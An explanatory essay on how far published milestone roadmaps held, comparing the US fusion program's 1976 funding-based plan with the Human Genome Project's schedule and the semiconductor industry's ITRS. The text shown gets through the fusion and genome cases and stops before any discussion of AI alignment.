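# Milestone roadmaps in fusion energy, genomics and semiconductors: which schedules held, and what this says about AI alignment research

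## What a milestone roadmap is, and how to judge whether one held

A milestone roadmap is a published plan that lists dated intermediate results on the way to a stated goal. Governments and industries have used such plans to steer large research programs, with very uneven results. When the Human Genome Project began in 1990, its sponsors told the US Congress that it would finish by the end of 2005. It finished in April 2003 (NHGRI, *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project*, 2003). The American chip industry's 1994 roadmap allowed three years for each new generation of manufacturing, and the industry took two (ITRS, *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors*, 2001). By contrast, the US Energy Research and Development Administration aimed for a demonstration fusion reactor in 1998 in the reference case of its plan (ERDA, *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement*, 1976),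 and no such plant exists. Private firms now promise the first commercial fusion plants for the early 2030s (Gibney, *Nuclear-fusion firm says plant will deliver electricity to grid*, 2026).

### The three fields in brief

In fusion, the reaction that powers the Sun, light atomic nuclei merge into heavier ones and release energy. The easiest fuel is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they merge only when they collide at high speed, which in practice requires a temperature of about 100 million degrees. At that temperature the electrons come loose from their atoms and the gas becomes a plasma. If the plasma touches a wall, it picks up impurities and cools, and if it loses its heat too soon, it releases less energy than it took to make. ERDA expressed the requirement as a product, *nτ*, where *n* is the density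 of the plasma and *τ* is how long it holds its energy. The product has to pass a threshold that depends on the fuel and the temperature, so a thinner plasma has to hold its energy for longer. The tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that confines the plasma with magnetic fields, was the leading design in 1976 and still is.

Physicists measure a fusion experiment's success by its energy gain, Q, which is the fusion energy released divided by the energy delivered to the fuel. A Q above 1 is scientific breakeven. The National Ignition Facility in California, which uses lasers instead of magnets, was the first to pass it, though only briefly. But Q leaves out the electricity the machine draws, and no fusion experiment has yet produced more electricity than it consumed, according to *Miliarde de dolari pentru a prinde „Soarele într-o sticlă”*, a report by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 that cites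 the Financial Times.

A genome is the complete set of genetic instructions for building and maintaining an organism. Sequencing it means working out the order of the bases, the chemical "letters" of DNA, as yourgenome's *When was the Human Genome Project completed?* explains. The human genome has about 3 billion bases. Laboratories read DNA in short pieces and then assemble them, so a sequence can be more or less complete, and the Human Genome Project distinguished two grades. A draft has more gaps and errors than a finished sequence, which has fewer than one error per 10,000 letters and gaps only where current technology cannot reliably read the DNA. NHGRI counted about 150,000 gaps in the working draft of June 2000 and fewer than 400 in the finished version of April 2003.

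Each new generation of chip manufacturing, or technology node, shrinks the features on a chip to about 0.7 times their former length. The same circuit then takes up about half the area (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5), so about twice as many components fit on the same piece of silicon. The industry names each node by a length in nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). For many years that length was half the spacing between neighbouring metal lines on a memory chip, and the sequence ran 180, 130, 90, 65 nanometres.

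Moore's law is the observation, later an industry target, that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, though the stated period has varied. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore, who later chaired Intel, wrote of a doubling every year. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* gives 18 months in its 2001 edition and 24 months in its 2007 edition. Over ten years, these three rates produce increases of roughly 1,000, 100 and 32 times, so a claim that the industry "kept to Moore's law" means little unless it specifies the doubling period.

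### Targets, forecasts and conditional schedules

The 1992 chip roadmap shows a milestone roadmap in its simplest form. Its summary table, reprinted in Spencer and Seidel's *International Technology Roadmaps*, has six columns, one for every third year from 1992 to 2007. The smallest feature size falls from 0.5 micrometres in the first column to 0.10 in the last. Other rows give the memory capacity, chip size and processing cost for each date.

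A *milestone* is one intermediate result in a roadmap, with a date and a test of whether the program has reached it. In the 1976 fusion plan, the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor, the first tokamak meant to burn deuterium and tritium, was due to operate in mid-1981. The test matters as much as the date. To count a chip node as reached, the 2001 edition of the ITRS required one company to ship more than 10,000 chips a month from production equipment and a second to start production within three months. A laboratory prototype or production by only one company would not meet this test, but most of the industry could still be making older chips when the milestone was met.

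A *target* is a date or value that a program commits to reaching. The genome project set one when it promised Congress that it would finish by the end of 2005 for about $3 billion. A *forecast* is a date or value that its author thinks most likely, whether or not anyone has committed to it. Moore made one in 1965 when he wrote that a chip would carry 65,000 components by 1975. *A Compact Model of Silicon-Based Nanowire Field Effect Transistor for Circuit Simulation* (2014) quotes the passage.

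Targets and forecasts can concern the same event and disagree. The fusion company Helion has a target of supplying Microsoft with electricity by 2028. In a forecast reported by Antena 3, Alain Bécoulet, chief scientist of ITER, the international fusion experiment in southern France, rules out connecting a fusion plant to the grid within the next five to ten years. If Helion doesn't deliver electricity by the end of 2028, it will have missed its target and Bécoulet will have been right. If it does, his forecast will have been wrong, but he won't have broken a commitment.

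The line is harder to draw in the chip roadmaps. The 2001 edition describes its dates as forecasts of the earliest introduction of leading-edge technology. The 2007 edition describes the ITRS as "not so much a forecasting exercise" as a way to show where research should focus, and states that no participating company commits itself to the targets. The figures in red are not targets. They mark cells where nobody knew how to manufacture what the table called for, and the roadmap warns readers to take them only as a sign of where progress might stop. Yet the roadmap also accepts, "to a certain extent", the view that it was a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies measured one another against it. The dates that were not red are perhaps best read as targets for the industry as a whole, which no single firm had committed to meet.

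A *conditional schedule* applies only if stated conditions are met, such as a level of funding. ERDA's 1976 fusion plan is the clearest case among the three programs. It laid out five funding paths, ranging from one that might never lead to a practical fusion system to one that aimed for a demonstration plant around 1990. The 1998 date belongs only to the middle path.

### Four questions to ask of any schedule

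To judge whether a roadmap held, we need to know whether the program met its date, whether it delivered the promised scope, what it cost, and whether anyone revised the date or scope along the way. A program can do well on one of these and badly on another, and "on schedule" usually means only that it met its date.

The target date also needs care, because most long programs have had several. *Feds finish human genetics map early*, published by Relias Media at the time, reported that genome project officials had moved the completion date partway through from 2005 to the end of 2003. April 2003 is earlier than both, so the verdict is the same either way. The choice matters a great deal for ITER. *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor*, in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, reports that the start of experiments has moved to 2034 after cracks appeared in the cooling pipes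 of a heat shield. That is nine years later than the previous date of 2025 and about 18 years later than first planned. The fair measure is the first published date, with later ones noted beside it.

A project can meet its schedule and still fall short of its planned scope. The committees behind the chip roadmaps at first expected 45-nanometre processors to run at 10 gigahertz, or ten billion cycles a second, but they ran at 3 to 4. Someone who checks only whether the features shrank on time will miss this shortfall. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) attributes such estimates to taking technical solutions for granted long before anyone had developed them. The genome project instead underestimated what it would deliver. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Research Goals* lists 52,000 markers on the physical map against a goal of 30,000, 3.7 million mapped human variations against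 a goal of 100,000, and 99% of the gene-containing part of the sequence against a goal of 95%.

Costs should be compared in constant money. NHGRI, reporting on its own work, put the cost of the genome project at $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, against the roughly $3 billion Congress had been told about, in the same dollars. ERDA forecast that fusion work up to the start of the demonstration reactor would cost about $15 billion in 1978 dollars. The chip roadmaps had no such total, because the companies paid for their own research and factories. Spencer and Seidel give only the cost of the roadmapping exercise, about $1 million a year. The industry did schedule the cost of its product, so cost comparisons for chips are mostly about that. The 1992 table has the price of processing a square centimetre of silicon falling from $4.00 to $3.50 over fifteen years.

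Revising a roadmap is not in itself a failure. ERDA's planners called their plan a "living document" and warned against following it blindly, and Spencer and Seidel concede that roadmaps are out of date as soon as they are written. A revision should be judged by its direction and the reason for it. The genome project rewrote its first five-year plan in 1993 because work was going faster than expected, and it published a third plan in 1998. Those rewrites make it harder to know which goals to measure the results against, since the Department of Energy table does not date the goals. A goal set late, when the people running a program already know what they can do, is easier to beat than one set at the start.

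This problem is acute in the chip roadmaps. From 1999 the committee published a full edition in odd years and an update in even ones. A schedule corrected every year will be nearly right by the time the event arrives, whatever date it first gave. The remedy is to pick one early edition and judge the outcome against it. The 1994 roadmap put the 130-nanometre generation in 2004, and the 2001 edition of the ITRS put it in 2001, three years sooner. The 1994 roadmap gives the year of first shipment and the 2001 edition the year of volume production, which comes later, so if anything the gap understates how far ahead of schedule the industry was.

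### When the condition fails

The four questions apply to a conditional schedule only if its condition was met. "A demonstration reactor in 1998, given this budget" makes no claim about what happens on a smaller budget. If Congress grants less and 1998 passes without a reactor, whether the schedule held is undefined, because nobody saw whether the full budget would have been enough. Judging what that budget would have bought requires evidence other than the missed date.

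This reasoning could excuse any missed date unless the condition meets two requirements. It has to be in the plan beforehand, since almost any program that misses a date can find something it lacked. It also has to lie outside the work whose pace the schedule predicts. ERDA made the 1998 date depend on both funding and "adequate progress" in physics and engineering. Funding is a fair condition because, as the planners noted, it was for others to decide. But the schedule was itself a prediction of progress, so if slow progress also excused a missed date, no outcome could count against the plan.

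There are three competing explanations for why some programs kept to their schedules and others did not. The first is that a schedule depends on funding, so it holds if the money it assumes arrives and slips if not. The second is that it depends on starting with a working method, so it holds if the program can already do the task on a small scale and only has to make it faster and cheaper, and slips if someone still has to find out how to do it. The third is that a shared schedule helps bring about the progress it describes, because many separate organisations can see from the published dates when each has to be ready.

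## The case that funding decides: the 1976 plan for fusion power

Fusion is the best case for the funding explanation. People who hold this view argue that a working fusion plant always depended on money rather than time, and that the United States chose not to spend what was needed. In *Fifty years of U.S. fusion research* (2002), the physicist Stephen Dean wrote that fusion had been ready for engineering development for more than twenty years, and he blamed a "weak-willed government" for not funding and managing the work. Dean is a partisan, since he chaired the committee that prepared ERDA's 1976 plan. But the argument deserves consideration because that plan estimated what meeting each date would cost before anyone knew what the budgets would be.

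### Five budgets, five dates

The planners divided the factors that would set the program's pace into policy variables and technical variables. The policy variables were the country's perceived need for fusion, its intent (what it expected by when, and with what priority) and funding. The technical variables were the physics and engineering results. People outside the program would decide the policy variables, so ERDA prepared five plans, called Logics, instead of one.

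| Logic | How the work would proceed | Demonstration reactor | Cost from fiscal 1978 until the reactor starts (1978 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, level-of-effort research | An arbitrary budget pays for basic understanding | No date | No total |
| II, moderately expanding | A new project waits until money comes free | Early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
| III, aggressive | A new project starts when the science justifies it | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
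| IV, accelerated | Many problems run in parallel, and money is a secondary limit | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| V, maximum effective effort | The program gets every reasonable request at once | Around 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Logic III was the reference case, and its main line of development was a series of increasingly large tokamaks. The Princeton Large Torus had started up in December 1975. Two more machines, Doublet III and the Poloidal Divertor Experiment, were due in early 1978. They would run on ordinary hydrogen and test whether performance improved with a different plasma shape or with magnetic fields that steer stray particles away from the wall. The Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor would follow in 1981 and burn fusion fuel.

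Everything after that was still only planned. Work on the next machine would start in 1979 and finish in 1985. The planners had not decided whether it would be a prototype power reactor or an ignition test reactor, which would aim for the point where fusion reactions keep the plasma hot without outside heating. An Experimental Power Reactor, begun in 1985, would produce net electricity from 1991. Work on the demonstration reactor would run from 1991 to 1998. A separate engineering test reactor, begun in 1982, would test materials and components.

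These dates left little time to learn from one machine before starting the next. Work on the 1985 machine would begin two years before the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor ran, and work on each later machine would begin in the year its predecessor was finished. ERDA acknowledged the danger in general terms. It wrote that the same money could buy an earlier date if the program accepted more risk, which meant taking the next step with less research and fewer demonstrated results.

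The plan also included other designs in case the tokamak failed. The most advanced was the magnetic mirror, an open-ended device with stronger magnetic fields at its ends to turn escaping particles back. Under Logic III, a mirror could lead to a demonstration reactor around 2004, and one of the remaining designs could do so around 2007. To keep the cost down, the planners assumed they would drop some designs along the way. They budgeted for three prototype or ignition machines, two experimental power reactors and one demonstration reactor.

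### Working forward and working back

ERDA called this "roll-forward" planning because the planners started from the machines of the day and worked out what should come next. They thought it insufficient and added "roll-back" planning, in which they started from the finished power plant and worked out what must be proved before it can be built.

The plan lists 21 program elements. Four concern physics: how the plasma's behaviour changes with size, current, density and temperature; how to keep impurities out; how much plasma pressure a given magnetic field can hold; and how burning fuel behaves. The other 17 are engineering problems, including superconducting magnets, tritium handling, maintenance, safety and economics.

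Each element had to go through four classes of test. Early tests, together with theory, define the problem. High-confidence tests use models and experimental machines. Definitive tests give designers the scaling laws they need for the reactor, and full-scale prototype tests show that the element is ready for the reactor. ERDA drew a timeline for each element with the four classes marked on it. Anyone proposing an expensive machine then had to state which elements it would test and at what level.

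Under the plan, ERDA would also assess the tokamak in 1979, the mirror in 1982, and the remaining designs in 1985. It would rate the physics and the engineering of each separately as good, fair or poor, and the ratings would determine whether the program moved ahead, waited or changed approach. If the tokamak did badly in 1979, managers could put off choosing the next machine until 1983, when they would know more about mirrors.

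The 1976 plan contained much more than a date and a budget request, and some fusion advocates still treat it as a model. *Magnetic Confinement Fusion Program Plan Posted* (2021), from Fusion Power Associates, the foundation Dean led, announced that all four volumes were online and called for a new plan of the same kind, with milestones, decision points and detailed costs.

### Why a faster program could cost less

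The totals look odd at first. Logic IV would deliver a reactor about five years before Logic III and cost about $750 million less.

Most of the money was for running the program rather than building machines. In Logic III, operating costs make up $9.0 billion of the $15.5 billion total. These costs recur every year the program runs, averaging about $360 million over 28 fiscal years in Logic II, $430 million over 21 years in Logic III, and $520 million over 16 years in Logic IV. The yearly cost rises with the pace, but the number of years falls faster, so total operating costs drop from $10.1 billion to $9.0 billion and then to $8.3 billion. Building the tokamaks costs $2.63 billion in all three cases.

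Logic V is an exception to this pattern. Its operating costs are about the same as Logic IV's, but its construction costs nearly double, from $5.7 billion to $10.8 billion. Much of the increase is for alternatives to the tokamak, whose construction budget rises from $2.0 billion to $4.9 billion.

The saving depends on the assumption that spending more per year shortens the research, which can't be tested from the totals. If a physics problem takes ten years to solve whatever the budget, a program that spends faster just spends more. The estimated saving had also disappeared by 1979. *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg, 2000), a history written for Congress, reports that the Department of Energy, which had absorbed ERDA, gave a House committee estimates that year of $12.1 billion in 1981 dollars for a demonstration plant in 1995 and $11.9 billion for one in 2000.

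On those figures, a five-year delay would have saved almost nothing in total, but it would have cut the peak yearly cost from more than $1 billion to $700 million. Rowberg thinks these peaks are the likely reason the government did not choose the faster program. Congress votes money a year at a time, so a total spread over two decades doesn't appear in any single budget.

### "Might never" and "never"

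The plan's best-known legacy is a chart that has circulated online for years. It compares the plan's funding paths with what Congress actually provided. The lowest path, at roughly $1 billion a year in recent money, is labelled "fusion never", and actual spending runs close to that path or below it. Daily Kos' *1978 Proposal for fusion energy funding vs. actual* (2013), a post on an American political site, also uses the plan to argue that funding stayed below what fusion required, and blames conservative policies from the Reagan administration onwards.

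The label is stronger than what the planners wrote. They said of Logic I that if the pace continued, "a practical fusion power system might never be built", but a few pages later they said this level of funding would lead to a demonstration reactor "far out in time". Neither passage gives a sum below which fusion becomes impossible. The planners also warned that optimism or pessimism about the research "substantially affects" the projected date, and their graph marks both pessimistic and reference dates. A chart with one date for each budget leaves out these qualifications and the technical half of the plan's variables.

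The post is also wrong about when the shortfall began. The government chose a slower pace than ERDA's reference case while Gerald Ford was still president, and Jimmy Carter's administration did not make up the difference. In his first budget, Reagan requested more money for fusion, $460 million compared with $396 million the year before, while cutting the request for renewable energy research from $654 million to $242 million. According to Rowberg, the administration's requests for fusion did not drop sharply until fiscal 1986.

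### The money that came

At first Congress was more eager than the administration. In 1976 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy learned that a demonstration reactor would not be ready until 2005 to 2010. It called the delay unacceptable, told the program to aim for the late 1990s, and added money. For fiscal 1977 Congress provided $312 million, slightly more than the $304 million in Logic III.

Official support for fusion peaked, on paper, with the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act, which Carter signed on 7 October 1980. The act (U.S. Congress, *Public Law 96-386*, 1980) required a fusion engineering device to be operating by 1990 at the latest and set a national goal of a demonstration plant "at the turn of the twenty-first century". Carter's signing statement, *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980* (1980), gave the year as 2000. The Department of Energy had opposed an earlier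 version of the bill as unrealistically ambitious, according to *Congress authorizes faster magnetic-fusion program* (Physics Today, 1980).

An act of this kind only authorises spending, and Congress must appropriate the money separately each year. *Starpower* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1987), a study by Congress's technology advisers, notes that the act recommended doubling the fusion budget in constant dollars within seven years, but that Congress never appropriated the increase. *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean, 2004) states that the act's provisions were never implemented.

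The table below shows the gap in millions of constant 1978 dollars. Rowberg lists appropriations in 2000 dollars, so the last column converts them using the ratio his figures imply for 1978.

| Fiscal year | Logic II | Logic III | Appropriated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 303 | 410 | 325 |
| 1982 | 403 | 755 | 322 |
| 1985 | 415 | 686 | 273 |
| 1990 | 613 | 746 | 173 |
| 1995 | 600 | 1,041 | 168 |
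| 1997 | 582 | 703 | 101 |

Over fiscal years 1978 to 1998, the period Logic III covers, appropriations totaled about $4.5 billion in 1978 dollars, 29% of the $15.5 billion in the plan. This was also only about two-fifths of what was required over the same years by Logic II, the slow path, which scheduled a reactor for the 21st century. US funding kept pace with Logic II for two years and then fell below it.

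When budgets stopped growing, the program fell behind schedule and also lost facilities. The Department of Energy closed its large mirror machine before it had run. The mirror was the main alternative to the tokamak in the 1976 plan, so closing it removed the fallback that the decision points were meant to protect. The Office of Technology Assessment found in 1987 that the program couldn't afford to complete and operate some of the facilities it already had.

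The next large tokamak, a machine for reaching ignition, never got past the planning stage. It was known first as the Compact Ignition Torus and later as the Compact Ignition Tokamak. In 1988 Congress cited budget constraints and refused all the construction money requested for it. In 1990 the Fusion Policy Advisory Committee, chaired by former presidential science adviser Guyford Stever, tried to revive the project and recommended 2025 as the target for a demonstration plant. As Dean describes it, this schedule was also conditional. It assumed the ignition machine and a budget that would rise from $318 million in fiscal 1990 to $620 million in 1996. The department adopted the date but then cancelled the machine with Congress's consent, and the 1996 budget was $244 million.

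By 1995 reviewers had begun to plan for less money than the department wanted, which was $366 million for fiscal 1996, rising to about $860 million by 2002. A panel of the president's science advisers, chaired by John Holdren, judged this program "reasonable and desirable" but unrealistic, according to a summary by the American Institute of Physics (AIP). The panel spent most of its effort on a strategy costing about $320 million a year that would preserve the parts it considered most indispensable.

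Congress provided less than that too. Dean gives the appropriations as $365 million in fiscal 1995, $244 million in 1996 and $225 million in 1997. (Rowberg's figures for 1995 and 1997 are about $7 million higher.) The department's advisory committee had described what the program could do with $250 million and warned that significantly less would bring "a very painful conflict" among its goals, according to AIP's *Fusion Energy Advisory Committee Report* (1996). The cuts ended plans for a successor to the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor. Congress later ordered the department to shut down the test reactor itself and to leave ITER.

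Along with the cuts, Congress told the department to give up its "schedule-driven development strategy" and concentrate on the underlying science. In 1996, two years before the Logic III reactor was due, the advisory committee drew up a restructured program with no date for a demonstration plant. In 2000 the department still had no target for commercial fusion power.

### An excuse for the date is not evidence for it

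Funding fell far short of what the 1976 plan's schedule required, so the failure to meet that schedule does not show that the schedule was wrong.

A fair condition must also be independent of the work itself, and the sources disagree about whether funding was. The Office of Technology Assessment attributed the cuts to the federal deficit and a fading sense of urgency about energy, and was firm that poor technical results had not caused them. Conn (1999) goes further in *Reflections on Fusion's History*, arguing that every large rise or fall in support followed a major outside event and that scientific achievement alone never produced a sustained increase. Rowberg agrees about oil prices and the deficit, but adds that support declined partly because Congress came to realise that a practical plant was much further off than people had believed in the late 1970s.

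If Rowberg is right that slow progress helped cause the lack of money, then the lack of money can't fully excuse the slow progress. The order of events favours the funding explanation, at least for the early years. Appropriations were already about a fifth below Logic III in fiscal 1978, before the program had reached its first assessment. Cause and effect are harder to separate in the later years. In 1984 a House committee complained that officials now put practical fusion power 40 to 50 years away, but by then the program had spent five years on less money than even Logic II required. One would expect a smaller budget to lengthen their estimate, whatever they thought of the physics.

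Even if the lack of money fully excuses the missed date, it doesn't show that the date was right. The builder with $87,000 has not shown that he could have built the house in a year for the full price, and he may never have built one before. Advocates of the funding case often assume that the money would have worked, but the budget record shows only that it never came. Dean, for example, writes that fusion would likely have reached ignition by 2004 had the department built the Compact Ignition Tokamak. He may be right, but nobody built the machine, so we can't tell. Rowberg is more careful. He writes that with full funding, scientists "might" have proved fusion scientifically feasible on the projected schedule, and a demonstration plant could "possibly" have been running.

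There were reasons for doubt even at the time, when money was plentiful. In *Fusion* (1979), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, calculated that federal fusion spending over the previous six years was nearly one and a half times the total for the 23 years before that. It still thought it premature to assume that researchers had identified all the problems, since parts of the work were still basic research. Some delays had also come from the physics. GAO reported that milestones had slipped when particular designs ran into trouble and the program moved to others, and that earlier predictions of breakeven had been too optimistic.

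By ERDA's figures, the fusion experiments of 1976 were far from reactor conditions. Electrons in their plasmas were at a tenth to a fifth of the temperature a reactor needs. Particle beams heated the plasma with about 0.3 megawatts, and a reactor might need 100. The Princeton Large Torus, then the newest machine, had a plasma half a metre in radius and was designed to carry a million amperes; a reactor would need a radius of two to four metres and about ten million amperes. The planners were also extrapolating past a change predicted by theory, which held that the way heat escapes from the plasma would change significantly as electrons got hotter than they were in those experiments.

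They knew this, which is why the plan's variables include physics results as well as funding. The table of tokamak options under Logic III shows how much the schedule depended on those results. All the options belong to the same aggressive program, with new projects funded as the science justifies them, but they differ in the type of tokamak and the outcome of the 1979 assessment. The demonstration reactor runs in 1995 with optimistic results, in 1998 in the reference case, and in 2005 with pessimistic results. The dates therefore vary by ten years within a single funding path, compared with about fifteen years between Logic II and Logic V, which differ in funding. For a poor rating in 1979, the table gives no reactor date, only a note to reassess in 1982 using further results from the upgraded machines and the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor.

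## The case that a working method decides: the Human Genome Project

In 1976 no fusion experiment had released more energy than it took in. When the Human Genome Project began in 1990, laboratories had already been reading DNA, including some human DNA, for more than a decade. People who think the method decides the schedule emphasize this difference. They argue that a program that starts with a working method can estimate the remaining work by multiplication, and that errors in the estimate will show up early.

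The biologists who recommended the project took a similar view, describing sequencing in the National Research Council's *Mapping and Sequencing the Human Genome* (1988) as "ideally an exercise of production, not of research". *Human Genome Research*, a later US government account, goes further, claiming that the technology available soon after 1990 could have done the whole job, though at an unacceptable cost and over an unacceptable time. Even fusion's strongest advocates do not claim that the machines of 1976, in any number, could have supplied a city with electricity.

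### How the Sanger method reads DNA

The project relied on a method that Frederick Sanger and his colleagues in Cambridge, England, published in 1977. DNA is a chain made of four kinds of base, known as A, C, G and T. In Sanger's method, an enzyme copies the unknown strand one base at a time, always from the same starting point. The chemist supplies the four ordinary bases and a little of an altered version of one of them, say A, which stops the chain as soon as the enzyme adds it. Because the altered A is rare, most chains get past any particular A and stop at a later one. The tube ends up holding fragments of many lengths, all ending in A.

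Three more tubes do the same for C, G and T. An electric current then pulls the fragments through a gel. Shorter fragments travel faster, so the gel separates fragments that differ in length by a single base. If the A tube contains fragments of 3, 7 and 8 bases, then the third, seventh and eighth bases of the copy are A. Reading all four sets together, from the shortest fragment to the longest, gives the complete order of the bases.

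DNA sequencing was slow in 1988. A gel could resolve only 250 to 500 bases at a time, so reading 3 billion bases three times to catch errors would have taken at least 18 million readings. The National Research Council estimated that a skilled worker could produce 50,000 to 100,000 finished bases a year, and most of that worker's time went into preparing the DNA.

The method was also not yet accurate enough. The best laboratories made about one error in 5,000 bases, and most careful workers made about one in 1,000. The project later required fewer than one in 10,000. Bruce Alberts, who chaired the council's committee, recalled in NHGRI's 2003 announcement that its members had not been sure even 99.9% accuracy was possible. "Working method" therefore has to mean one that produced the right kind of result, but in tiny amounts and at somewhat lower quality than the project would need.

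### Why twenty centres could share the work

Short readings are useless unless someone knows where each belongs, and human DNA contains many repeated stretches that are easy to confuse, so the project made maps first. A genetic map orders landmarks by how often parents pass them on together. A physical map gives the distance between landmarks in bases. The project's planners favoured landmarks called sequence-tagged sites, short sequences that each occur only once in the genome. According to *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990), the first five-year plan of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy (DOE), their advantage was that any laboratory could look for them, so researchers could check one another's maps and combine maps made by different techniques.

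Researchers then cut the chromosomes into large pieces and inserted each piece into a bacterium, which copied it as it multiplied. These copied pieces are called clones. The researchers used the landmarks and overlaps to work out the order of the clones along each chromosome, and chose a set that covered it. A centre then took one clone, broke copies of it at random into small fragments and read those by Sanger's method. A computer joined the readings where they overlapped to produce a draft of the clone. Finishing the draft meant closing the remaining gaps and resolving the discrepancies, which took more labour than producing it.

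A centre could finish its clones without waiting for its neighbours, because the map already fixed where each clone belonged. Twenty centres in six countries eventually worked this way. Francis Collins led the project at NIH, Michael Morgan at the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, and Aristides Patrinos at DOE. Their paper, *The Human Genome Project* (2003), describes how they and others coordinated the work. Eight scientists took responsibility for particular chromosomes, and someone had to justify each of about 27,000 joins between clones. Centres rechecked a random selection of each other's files. If a centre fell behind on finishing, managers could give its share to another, although they never had to.

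Fusion work does not divide this way. A tenth of a power reactor does not produce a tenth of the electricity, and in ERDA's reference plan each large tokamak had to follow the one before it.

### The plan, and the price it depended on

The National Research Council recommended a 15-year project at $200 million a year, or $3 billion in all, with mapping to start at once and large-scale sequencing to come later. The committee wrote that "the needed capabilities do not yet exist" but that it was clear in outline how to develop them. It wanted projects that could each improve the scale or efficiency of the work five- to tenfold. The Los Angeles Times' *$3-Billion Effort to Map Every Human Gene Sought* reported that the panel wanted the money split among competing laboratories rather than given to one factory-like centre, because it expected competition to improve the technology faster.

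The 1990 plan turned this into goals for fiscal years 1991 to 1995. NIH and DOE committed to producing a genetic map with 600 to 1,500 landmarks and a physical map with a landmark about every 100,000 bases. They also planned to sequence 10 million bases of human DNA and 20 million from other organisms, mostly as practice. A finished base cost $2 to $5 at the time, and the agencies would not consider sequencing even one whole human chromosome until large-scale work cost no more than 50 cents a base.

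They wrote that it was "by no means certain" that improving existing methods would bring the price down far enough, and that the technology that eventually succeeded might be "still on the drawing board". They therefore also paid for research on entirely new methods. The largest genome anyone had completed was that of a virus, at 170,000 bases, and the human genome is nearly 18,000 times longer.

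The table shows what sequencing 3 billion bases would have cost at successive prices, and how long it would have taken. The first row assumes 250 working days a year.

| Stage | Price per finished base | Cost of 3 billion bases | Output | Time for 3 billion bases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice in 1990 | $2–5 | $6–15 billion | 2,000 bases per person per day, in the best laboratories | 6,000 person-years |
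| Practice in October 1998 | about $0.50 | $1.5 billion | 90 million bases a year | 33 years |
| 1998 goal for 2003 | under $0.25 | under $750 million | 500 million bases a year | 6 years |
| Result in November 2002 | under $0.09 | under $270 million | over 1,400 million bases a year | about 2 years |

At the 1990 price, sequencing alone would have cost two to five times the project's whole budget, which also had to pay for maps, databases and the genomes of other organisms. The promise to Congress therefore assumed that the price would fall at least four- to tenfold, and no one had yet achieved that. In the event it fell more than twentyfold, even before allowing for inflation. (The last row gives the price near the end. The project bought much of its sequence earlier and paid more for it.)

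The critics of the 1980s had a point. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate, estimated that sequencing the genome would take 100 years. According to *Notes from a Revolution*, in Issues in Science and Technology, he would have been about right if the technology had stayed as it was in 1985. To meet its schedule, the project needed both a working method and large improvements to that method.

But the two programs depended on different kinds of improvement. ERDA's planners had to guess how a plasma would behave under conditions nobody had reached, and if they guessed wrong, there could have been no reactor at all. For the genome planners, the main guess was how fast the cost of sequencing would fall. If it fell half as fast as they hoped, the project would finish later or cost more, but the sequence already produced would still be useful. They could also track the cost from year to year, though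 only roughly, because laboratories calculated it differently and a more accurate sequence cost more.

### Goals and results

| Goal | Set in | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic map with 600–1,500 landmarks | 1990 | 1995 | 3,000 landmarks, September 1994 |
| Physical map with a landmark every 100,000 bases (about 30,000) | 1990 | 1995, later 1998 | 52,000 landmarks, October 1998 |
| 600 research trainees a year | 1990 | 1995 | Dropped in 1993 |
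| Sequencing at 50 cents a base | 1990 | 1995–96 | About 50 cents in October 1998 |
| Sequencing capacity of 50 million bases a year | 1993 | 1998 | 90 million, October 1998 |
| 80 million bases finished, all organisms together | 1993 | 1998 | 291 million, October 1998 |
| Complete sequences of yeast and the bacterium *E. coli* | 1993 | 1998 | April 1996 and September 1997 |
| Working draft of the human genome | 1998 | End of 2001 | June 2000 |
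| One-third of the human genome finished | 1998 | End of 2001 | 55%, late 2001 |
| 500 million bases a year at under $0.25 each | 1998 | 2003 | Over 1,400 million at under $0.09, November 2002 |
| Finished human sequence | 1990 | End of 2005, later end of 2003 | April 2003 |

Collins gave Maher the 55% figure, which appears in *A Flood in Genomics*, an article in The Scientist. Most of the other results come from the agencies themselves.

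Officially, the project finished two and a half years early and cost $2.7 billion instead of about $3 billion, though this comparison may slightly overstate the saving. The $3 billion forecast covered the American program, and by 1998 NIH and DOE expected to produce only 60 to 70% of the sequence, with the Wellcome Trust and other foreign funders paying for the rest. If the $2.7 billion is American spending alone, the genome cost more than that. The finished sequence also left out the stretches that nobody could yet read, almost 8% of the genome according to yourgenome.

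NHGRI also announced that the project had met or surpassed all its goals. That is a fair description of the goals as they stood in 2003, but not of those set in 1990. In *A New Five-Year Plan for the U.S. Human Genome Project* (1993), Collins and Galas dropped the target of 600 trainees as "unattainable" because universities lacked the capacity to train that many people across several disciplines. They also moved the deadline for the detailed physical map from 1995 to 1998, and expected only a map about a third as detailed in the next two or three years.

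Sources disagree on the reasons for the 1993 revision. The U.S. Department of Energy attributes it to unexpected progress, while a study of the project's management by the IBM Center for The Business of Government found that Collins thought the project was falling behind schedule. Both can be right, because they concern different parts of the work. BioWorld, a biotechnology news service, reported at the time that mapping was ahead but sequencing was lagging and would have to speed up a hundredfold to meet the 2005 deadline. Collins and Galas thought the 50-cent price might be reached on time but that laboratories would still be reading DNA far too slowly.

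The goals they set for sequencing were also fairly easy. The official plan set a goal of 50 million bases a year, a rate at which sequencing the human genome would take 60 years. Scientists at a planning workshop had hoped for twice that capacity by 1998, at 25 cents a base, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which published the project's newsletter. The 25-cent price became a goal for 2003. Such choices explain part of the project's good record on intermediate goals. The final date is better evidence, since the sponsors fixed it in 1990, before they knew how quickly the work would go.

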